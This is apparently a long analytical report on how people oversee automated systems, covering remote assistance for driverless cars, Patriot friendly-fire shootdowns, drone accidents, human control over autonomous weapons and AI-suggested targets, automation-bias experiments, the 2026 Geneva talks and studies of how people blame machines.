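Remote agents who wait for a car to request help can assist only when its software flags uncertainty. They cannot correct a car that drives into a closed motorway lane without requesting help.

Better detection of the software's uncertainty can prevent more errors than better staff. Suppose the software would handle 1,000 situations wrongly, and the car requests help in 600 of them. Staff who answer 99% of requests correctly would prevent 594 errors, and perfect staff would prevent only six more. If the car requested help in 700 of the situations, the original staff would prevent 693 errors.

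Engineers could make the cars request help more readily, but most of the extra requests would come from cars that were about to do the right thing. Answering them takes staff time, and a wrong answer could override a correct decision. If staff sent the 1,000 cars in the staffing example 3,000 answers an hour and 99.9% were right, three an hour would still be wrong.

The companies reply that remote staff were never supposed to catch silent errors. They say the software has to handle every urgent danger alone, and advice from staff is an extra. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes supports this claim for ordinary driving. Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German certification firm, which examined its training and practices on site and confirmed that they follow the industry's guidance on remote assistance. An industry consortium wrote that guidance, with Aurora in a leading role. The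 audit took place before the wrong answer in Austin.

An older approach is to have people watch the cars constantly. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's 4,000 cars would need more than 1,300 people on duty at once. These operators could in principle notice a car heading for closed lanes. But like the driver of a Level 2 car, they would be supervising machines that rarely fail, and they would be doing it remotely and with a communication delay.

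## When military drones and automated weapons did what nobody expected

Soldiers who supervise automated weapons also have to catch rare errors, sometimes within a minute. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews twice shot down friendly aircraft after mistaking them for incoming missiles. Official inquiries published findings on both shootdowns but explained one far better than the other. The evidence for most later cases is weaker and may be only a manufacturer's statement, an anonymous source or an officer's guess.

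### The Tornado

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its computer classifies each track for the crew. In Iraq, the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery's crew. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, says the battery's crew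 had about one minute to decide and followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

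Other failures removed the usual safeguards. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The ministry says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working largely on its own, not that the weapon fired itself.

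The RAF's senior commander recommended that every aircraft check its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every kind of failure in that equipment. The board of inquiry also wanted closer coordination between the people who plan airspace use and those who run operations. It could not order changes to an American weapon, so it asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the United States did.

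### The Hornet

On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and judged that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. According to the official summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident".

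That confidence would have been justified if the batteries' errors were independent. But if both used the same software to classify the same flight path, the second would probably repeat the first one's error, so its report would add almost no evidence.

The summary is strong evidence for the sequence of events, but it does not explain why anyone mistook the aircraft for a faster missile. Shared software is a likely but unproven cause. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, supports this explanation by reporting that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked.

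### Why rare errors mattered so much

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots fired on about one friendly sortie in 20,000.

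The two figures differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If *f* is the chance of firing on a friendly sortie, 41,000 sorties produce 41,000 × *f* mistaken engagements alongside nine correct ones. For only one engagement in 100 to be a mistake, *f* would have to fall to about one in 450,000. A system tested mainly against missiles could seem excellent and still be dangerous when most of the aircraft around it are friendly.

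The board judged that a largely automatic protocol, run by operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, improving the links between air-defence systems and fixing the encrypted identification system. The identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

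Hawley traces the errors to decisions others had made years earlier. The crews' training didn't cover the test results on misclassification and consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley calls this automation bias, but warns against blaming the crews too heavily, since they did what they had been trained to do. He recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role and develop more expert crews.

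Operators who have more control and check every track may respond too slowly to a large attack. The same protocol had helped Patriots engage all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The Patriot crew already had the final decision on whether to fire at the Tornado, so restating that right would have changed little. The crew needed information from outside the battery and practice in questioning its computer.

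Similar mistakes still happen on crewed ships. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. The Navy's reports on this and other incidents during the same deployment cited human error, poor judgment, system problems and fatigue, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors* (2025).

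### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat ran into the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos, so the collision itself is well established. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says this was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

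The cause is much less certain. One anonymous source told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused the collision, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the two builders, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, declined to comment. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, but the pause does not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault.

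Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), gives a fuller explanation of an accident in June. A support boat was towing a BlackSea drone out to sea with the drone's engine in neutral and its autonomy off. Someone on the dock sent a mistaken command that released the lock on autonomous mode. In that mode the software had to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it. The drone sped off, swung from side to side and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. It then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain put his boat between them.

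Until it turned back, the drone may have been following a sensible rule in a situation nobody meant it to cover. The person controlling it from the dock made the mistake, and the captain on the water could see the danger but could not take control. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on, but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. Manson's account is plausible and fits this statement, but the Navy has not publicly confirmed that the operator made an error. In July 2026, about a year after the two accidents, three of Saronic's Corsair boats attacked an Iranian naval base in the first American combat use of sea drones, according to Janes.

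In an earlier accident, in November 2013, a drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Southern California, slightly injuring two sailors and causing $30 million of damage. The Navy blamed a malfunctioning control system and human error, according to a redacted official report that a newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request (Claims Journal, 2014). People were watching the drone from the ship and from the control tower at a naval base, but the Navy found that the tower had been slow to react, and it recommended action against the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop the drone.

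### The YFQ-42A

The YFQ-42A is a prototype uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force. On 6 April 2026 one crashed shortly after taking off from a company airfield in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

A safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot needs both figures to predict how strongly the aircraft will respond when a control surface moves. If they are wrong, a command meant to steady the aircraft may pitch it too far up or down. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the company corrected the software and resumed flights by 21 May, after a joint review with the Air Force.

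This is moderately strong evidence. The company had an interest in showing it had solved the problem quickly, but technical authorities approved the changes. A company that admits its own software was at fault is also more credible than one that blames somebody else. Its account does not explain how the miscalculation arose or why testing missed it.

The autopilot's short record is a partial explanation. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, the president of the company's aircraft business, said the firm had designed this autopilot for fighter-style manoeuvres and had flown it only about 43 times. The firm's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties. Even if 43 flights had passed without a crash, the true crash rate could still have been as high as one in 14 flights, at 95% confidence.

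### Ukrainian drones in the wrong country

In 2026, several Ukrainian attack drones strayed into Finland and the Baltic states, all allies of Ukraine. The table lists the main cases from March to May.

| Date | Place | What happened | Origin of the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Varėna district, Lithuania | One crashed after flying over Belarus | Ukrainian |
| 25 March | Krāslava region, Latvia | One entered from Russia and exploded | Probably Ukrainian |
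| 25 March | Auvere power station, Estonia | One hit a chimney, injuring nobody | Ukrainian |
| 29 March | Near Kouvola, Finland | Two crashed | At least one drone that crashed in Finland that month was Ukrainian |
| 7 May | Rēzekne, Latvia | A crash started a brief fire at an oil depot | Ukrainian |
| 19 May | Near Põltsamaa, Estonia | A NATO fighter shot one down | Probably Ukrainian |

Officials say none of these drones was meant for the country it reached, and the evidence is good. Ukraine was attacking Russian targets during each incident. Estonia's security service confirmed the origin of the drone at Auvere, and Kyiv apologised to Finland and Latvia. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts think Russian interference with satellite navigation is a likely cause, although small navigational errors can also grow on flights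 of up to 1,000 kilometres.

The interference begins with jamming, in which a powerful transmitter drowns out the real satellite signals. When the drone searches for a replacement, it picks up a stronger false signal (spoofing). Suppose a drone is flying north on its planned route and the false signal places it 50 kilometres east of its true position. The autopilot would steer it 50 kilometres west to correct an error that does not exist. The navigation display would then show the drone on course, so an operator relying on the display would see nothing wrong.

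False signals can also corrupt a drone's clock. According to the Latvian news site BB.lv, Ramsey Faragher, director of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, told The Telegraph that an onboard computer might calculate that ten years had passed, causing it to restart or lose control of the aircraft.

It is much less clear whether Russia means to send the drones into NATO countries. *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) quotes a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Moscow does this on purpose. Russia benefits from the embarrassment, and the Rēzekne crash helped bring down Latvia's prime minister. But jamming to protect a Russian port could also push drones off course, so where they land is weak evidence of intent. Russia claims that Ukraine launched attacks from Latvian airspace. *Russian Military Accuses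 Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (The Moscow Times, 2026) notes that Latvia had reported hours earlier that the drones crossed into its territory from Russia.

### The oil tanks at Rēzekne

The Rēzekne case may involve onboard software as well as jamming. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the long-range drones contained early forms of AI and searched for targets programmed in advance. A drone that had strayed into Latvia might have attacked oil tanks because they looked like the Russian ones it was meant to find.

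Kairišs suspected AI mainly because two drones had hit the same point, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). Reports disagree about where and when the drones crashed. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* dates the crashes to successive days and puts both near the depot, while The Moscow Times describes two crashes on the same morning, only one of them at the depot. Two drones with the same route and the same false signal might also come down close together without recognising anything. A document from the EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, shows that Kairišs had already raised the possibility of AI when he thought it too early to be sure of the drone's type.

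UNIAN notes that nobody has proved a cause. To test the AI explanation, investigators would need the drone's software or a record of its last minute of flight. A sharp turn towards the tanks would support Kairišs's explanation, while a straight descent would suggest that false position data had brought it there.

If he is right, one remedy for jamming has created another danger. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes navigation software that helps Ukrainian drones reach their targets when jamming is heavy. Such software needs to establish which country the drone is over as well as recognise its target. Otherwise, improving its ability to recognise oil tanks may make a stray drone more accurate at hitting tanks in the wrong country.

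### When a drone simply breaks

On 31 August 2025, an American MQ-9A Reaper lost power over the Middle East near the end of a 19-hour mission. A damaged wire, which had probably short-circuited after rubbing against something, shut down the fuel system and stopped the engine. The pilot, at a base in South Dakota, glided the drone for nearly ten minutes while the crew tried twice to restart the engine. The forced landing buckled the landing gear, and American forces destroyed the $23 million aircraft where it landed. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, takes these details from the Air Force's published investigation, so the evidence is strong.

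The Reaper's failure was mechanical, since a new wire would have fixed it. The crew kept control until the aircraft landed, and no software picked a wrong target or misjudged its surroundings. The YFQ-42A's failure was different, because a new computer running the same autopilot could have repeated the miscalculation.

People confuse the two partly because news of a crash usually comes out long before anyone knows the cause. On the day the YFQ-42A crashed, General Atomics could say only that it was investigating. A headline about a lost drone suggests a machine acting alone, even if a person was flying it and a wire had failed. Databases can add to the confusion. The OECD's software-generated entry *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes both drone-boat accidents to AI-related malfunctions, although one apparently began when a person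 sent the wrong command.

Commentators can also blame software before anyone knows which weapon fired. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the cause was under investigation. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* pointed to a Patriot and its software, while acknowledging a report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited sources who said at least one Kuwaiti jet was responsible. If they are right, the case is not evidence about the Patriot's software.

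Some accidents belong to both categories. The Tornado's failed power supply was an ordinary fault, but it led to two deaths only because the Patriot's criteria were broad enough to match a landing aircraft. A new part would have saved that Tornado, and narrower criteria would also have protected the next aircraft with a different fault.

### How much armed forces publish

Outsiders cannot calculate how often military machines behave unexpectedly, because armed forces release too little information. The Defense Science Board published a summary on the Patriot but kept its full report secret. The public waited more than 20 months for the findings on White's death. The GAO, the federal audit office, completed a report on the Navy's robotic systems in March 2025, and that report is also secret. For several days, Latvian officials avoided confirming where the Rēzekne drones came from, although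 they reportedly had evidence of it.

The cases that become public are unusual. They tend to involve expensive equipment, allied victims or a crash in a country at peace, where police and reporters can reach the wreckage. A cheap drone that hits the wrong building near the front may leave nothing to examine, and the army that launched it may never learn of the mistake. Even with a complete list of such errors, nobody could calculate a failure rate without the number of flights, which armies at war have good reason to hide.

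## How much control a person can keep over an autonomous weapon

A commander who does not know how often a weapon makes mistakes can still limit where it flies, how long it searches and what it may attack. Someone can also watch it in use and stop an attack, but this is harder when there is too little time for each decision, when jamming cuts the radio link, or when software suggests more targets than people can review.

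### Too little time to decide

The Patriot crew that fired on the RAF Tornado had about a minute to decide. An incoming missile can leave even less time, so air-defence systems have had automatic modes for decades. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the modes of the US Army's Patriot and of Aegis, a similar system on Navy ships. In manual mode, an operator examines each radar track and labels it friendly, unknown or hostile. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out the threats and the operator orders the launch. In automatic mode, the software fires at whatever meets its set parameters, and an operator can only halt the engagement.

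Commanders can choose those parameters beforehand and decide when to use automatic mode. They might allow it only during a missile attack, and only against objects with the speed and path of a ballistic missile. Once it is on, nobody has time to ask why an object fits the description. This should matter less for ballistic missiles than for other targets, because few other objects fly like them, but Patriot crews still mistook a Navy Hornet fighter jet for an Iraqi missile.

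### A broken radio link

Some manufacturers now design weapons to work without a data link. In July 2026 a Stockholm firm, Nordic Air Defence, showed journalists a half-kilogram interceptor that attacks other drones and can operate with or without a link, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor*. The lack of an operator is easier to accept here because the target has nobody on board.

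Before launch, a person can set an area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets. They can also choose whether the weapon should return, land or carry on if it loses contact. Once contact is lost, nobody can call off the attack if circumstances change.

A time limit can greatly reduce this risk. Suppose that civilian lorries the software would mistake for military ones enter the search area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one appears within *t* hours is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), which is under 1% for a five-minute flight but 45% for a six-hour patrol. A smaller area, or one with less traffic, would also lower the risk.

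Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate work only if the weapon can keep to them. A boundary on a map restrains a drone only while the drone can determine its position correctly, and false satellite signals probably helped send Ukrainian drones into Latvia and Estonia. A timer is harder to disrupt, provided that it does not take the time from the same signals.

### More targets than people can review

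On 13 January 2026, at a US military range in Florida, one operator directed three armed drones against three targets at once. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that Auterion, which supplied the software, called this a world first. The operator set the objectives and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation and final guidance, according to company material in Defense and Munitions. One person can probably assess three targets, but would have only two seconds for each if 30 drones reached their targets in the same minute.

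Commanders can decide in advance to cap the number of simultaneous attacks, add reviewers or always require a longer check for some targets, such as buildings. If they don't, reviewers lose the time to consider each target separately.

### AI-suggested targets in the Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 started a public dispute about how carefully people review the targets that software suggests. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that Maven got information to senior commanders within minutes, instead of the hours or days it used to take. Before the war, 20 people in an Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff,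 some of whom might have noticed errors.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Mother Jones, which quotes him, argues that AI was making lethal recommendations and that people did not appear to oversee them well enough. It also quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who told a congressional hearing on 16 September that American forces had struck more than 3,000 targets in the first week and 13,000 by the ceasefire. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, wrote in June that xAI's model Grok had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He was arguing for the military importance of Elon Musk's data centres, so he had a reason to emphasise Grok's role.

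Stanley's figures average one target every three minutes, but each review could have taken longer, because reviewers can work in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Twenty reviewers on duty throughout the 96 hours could have given each target almost an hour of one person's time. Neither the pace nor Hegseth's assurance shows whether the reviews were thorough. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to disclose how many people reviewed the targets, what they could see and how often they refused approval.

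Mother Jones reports that American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in Minab in February and killed more than 150 people, most of them young children. Early American coverage focused on whether Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven uses, had selected the school. Regardless of Claude's role, it matters whether the people who approved the strike had enough time, and recent enough information, to recognise a school.

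A similar dispute concerns Lavender. According to Feldstein, Israel used this software to identify 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets in the first weeks of the war. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) cautions against treating such software as an autonomous weapon, because it suggests targets but does not carry out attacks. Early reports claimed that reviewers had only seconds for each name. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. The level of uncertainty they accept can matter more than the length of the review. If commanders accepted a list on which one name in ten was wrong, reviewers would have to find 3,700 errors among the 37,000 names.

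### Whether people question the computer

Even with enough time, reviewers may accept a wrong suggestion because a computer made it. This is called automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

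People with the least background in AI changed about 20% of their answers after advice from the AI, while those with a moderate background changed 25% and those with the most changed 16%. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to rely on it, and greater knowledge seems to make them more selective. These figures include people who correctly abandoned a wrong answer, so they measure reliance on the advice and not only automation bias.

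Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These percentages are of all rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would follow it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after allowing for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds and background in AI.

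The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. That is a sensible response, but the civilians hardly showed it. Military training may explain the difference, but so may the cadets' choice of a military career, or the fact that they took the test three years after the civilians.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. The researchers seem to have included people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. They counted 516 rounds with correct AI advice, close to the total of about 524 expected for 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

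People sometimes reject good advice, with terrible results. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

The cadets' results may also be better than an army could expect in a real targeting room. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a reviewer who starts from a computer's list has no independent answer to compare with it. Officers could record their own judgment first, but this would use some of the time the software saves. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate.

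### What the Patriot and Aegis crews show

CSET compares the Patriot and Aegis, because they have similar automatic functions, to examine how an organisation affects its operators' trust. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave its crews another reason to trust it. But the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the mistaken engagements of 2003, and a person confirmed the launch. Breaking Defense adds that the Army brought in measures to put people firmly in control after the Tornado's loss, but a Patriot later shot down the Hornet.

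Aegis lets its crew automate the work in smaller parts, by separately switching on electronic queries to aircraft, identification of radar tracks and removal of false tracks, such as those caused by bad weather. CSET's *Summary AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that an organisation can reduce automation bias through training and procedures, though mishaps remain possible. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two systems, which face different traffic on land and at sea. Without error rates for both, the comparison cannot show how much the Navy's approach helps. The USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, shot down a Hornet in 2024.

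### The Swedish test, step by step

In a January 2026 test in Sweden, a drone chose and bombed an armoured engineering vehicle under conditions that made human control easier than it would be on a battlefield. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The table lists the points at which a person could have intervened, and how much of that control would have remained if jamming had cut the link after launch.

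| Stage | What a person did or could have done | If the link had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the mission and its parameters | The settings still apply |
| Start | Pressed the button, but could have held back | The decision is already made |
| Search | The standby pilot could have taken over | Nobody can take over |
| Ranking | The pilot could have rejected the drone's choice | The drone's choice stands |
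| Approach | The pilot could have turned the drone away | The drone continues unless its settings stop it |
| Release | The pilot had a last chance to stop the attack | Nobody can stop it |
| Afterwards | People could check the result and change the settings | They may not learn what the drone hit |

With a working link, the pilot had less than two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission. Without one, the last human decision would have come at the start, up to five minutes before the strike. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers more than four kilometres in that time, so one could enter the range after launch and be there when the weapon struck.

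The pilot never intervened, so the test shows little about whether the pilot could have stopped a bad attack. The organisers could have tested this by driving an unexpected civilian vehicle up to the target during the approach. The public evidence is also limited. TechRadar notes that the drone's maker, BAE Systems Bofors, did not mention the strike in its release about the event.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software's developer, Scaleout, explains how this kind of ranking works. It describes what appears to be a separate flight on a different drone. The software looked for three types of military vehicle and gave each object it detected a weighted score, using criteria that people can set for the mission. It could switch to a higher-scoring target without human approval. If it lost sight of a target, it flew to the last known position and searched again.

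Scaleout says the drone located its targets to within one or two metres, which is impressive in fog at −18°C, but that figure does not measure how often the software identified a vehicle correctly. The weights an operator sets only rank types of vehicle by importance, so the operator cannot use them to indicate that the crew of a particular vehicle is trying to surrender.

### The American rules

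The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get input from an operator. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships from sudden attack.

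Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version of the directive as American policy in May 2026. Other policy has moved towards faster use of AI. According to Mother Jones, Hegseth ordered the armed forces in January to embed AI in every part of the "kill chain", the process from finding a target to attacking it. Much of that software will only make suggestions, so even if its users have little time to think, it will not count as an autonomous weapon or need the directive's special approval.

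### The text agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group adopted a non-binding text on autonomous weapons in early September 2026 (on the 4th according to Prompt Media, the 5th according to TechRadar). The United States and Russia had pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgment and control. TechRadar reports that Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters these changes had greatly weakened the product of three years' work.

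The changes kept the principle of human control. According to Tom's Hardware, the experts concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgment and control. But the principle alone does not specify when a person must exercise that judgment, so a state could claim to respect it whether it relies on limits set before launch or requires approval for every strike. An earlier draft, from May 2025, was more specific about one danger. Kahn and colleagues note that it included an instruction for states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

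The experts listed elements for a future agreement without deciding whether it should be legally binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked the convention's November review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference ended early on 21 November without granting that mandate. It gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

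The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Ukraine, which has a strong military interest in these weapons, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

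Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. The general laws of war still apply in the meantime (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), but the convention has no specific rules for autonomous weapons.

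### Limits before launch and approval afterwards

Limits set in advance can give a person real control over an autonomous weapon. A commander who sends one to an empty stretch of coast for ten minutes, with permission to attack only radar transmitters, has ruled out most possible victims. The commander may also have had hours to study the area and consult a lawyer. An operator watching the last seconds of an attack has no time for either. According to George and colleagues, meaningful human control requires that the machine's behaviour follow the reasons of the relevant people and that at least one person be responsible for it. A person could meet both conditions without pressing a button at the last moment.

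This argument weakens if circumstances change after launch. The attack is then based on the commander's earlier reasons, and the commander might no longer want it. Someone may still be answerable for the launch, but that person did not judge whether this particular attack was lawful.

A person's approval adds very little to the decision if they have two seconds to give it, see only the software's label for a target and have no practical way to refuse. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that reduce people's mental work also encourage them to rely on the system's judgment instead of their own. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The report recommends that the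 Pentagon certify weapons before it awards contracts.

A government can accept both arguments by counting narrow limits as control and refusing to count a two-second approval. It is harder to agree on how wide the limits may be. A ten-minute search for radars on an empty coast is easy to defend, but a six-hour search for lorries near a town is not if the chance of meeting a civilian lorry that the software would attack is anything like the 45% in the example above.

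## How people judge a machine's mistake

Even a weapon with narrow limits will sometimes hit a lorry it should have spared, and a driverless car with a low crash rate will sometimes hit a pedestrian. How people judge those mistakes affects what juries award and what governments allow. Public fear is only loosely related to the safety record. Americans became more afraid of driverless cars after two deaths in March 2018, but opinion has shifted more in other years when no single crash obviously explains the change.

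### When the driver and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and their colleagues asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had two drivers, one to steer and one to step in if the first made an error. Either driver could be a person or a machine, so the scenarios included both a Level 2 car, whose driver supervises software, and a car whose software supervises the driver.

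In one version of the crash, the first driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the second failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the earlier studies they also rated how far each had caused the death. For the machine, they rated either the car or the company that made it. The person received the higher rating in all five studies, but the gap varied widely.

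| Date | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 389 online volunteers | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| May 2017 | 382 online volunteers | A short description | 17.5 |
| September 2017 | 786 online volunteers | A short description | 16.9 |
| January 2019 | 375 online volunteers | A mock news article | 10.7 |
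| March 2019 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | A mock news article | 2.6 |

The two studies from 2019 had the same design, so their results probably differ because different kinds of people took part. The volunteers were people who did small paid tasks on a website. Those in the earlier studies were typically in their early thirties, while half of the national sample was 49 or older. The national sample's blame scores were about 66 for the machine and 68.5 for the person, so most Americans would probably blame both heavily, and the person slightly more.

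The machine also received less blame when it shared the driving with a person. In the May 2017 study, its blame score was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a person supervised it, although it made the same mistake in both cases. If that held for the general public, a carmaker could reduce its share of the blame by adding a human supervisor, even one who did nothing useful. But the national study did not include a car without a human driver, so this effect may also be much smaller beyond the online volunteers.

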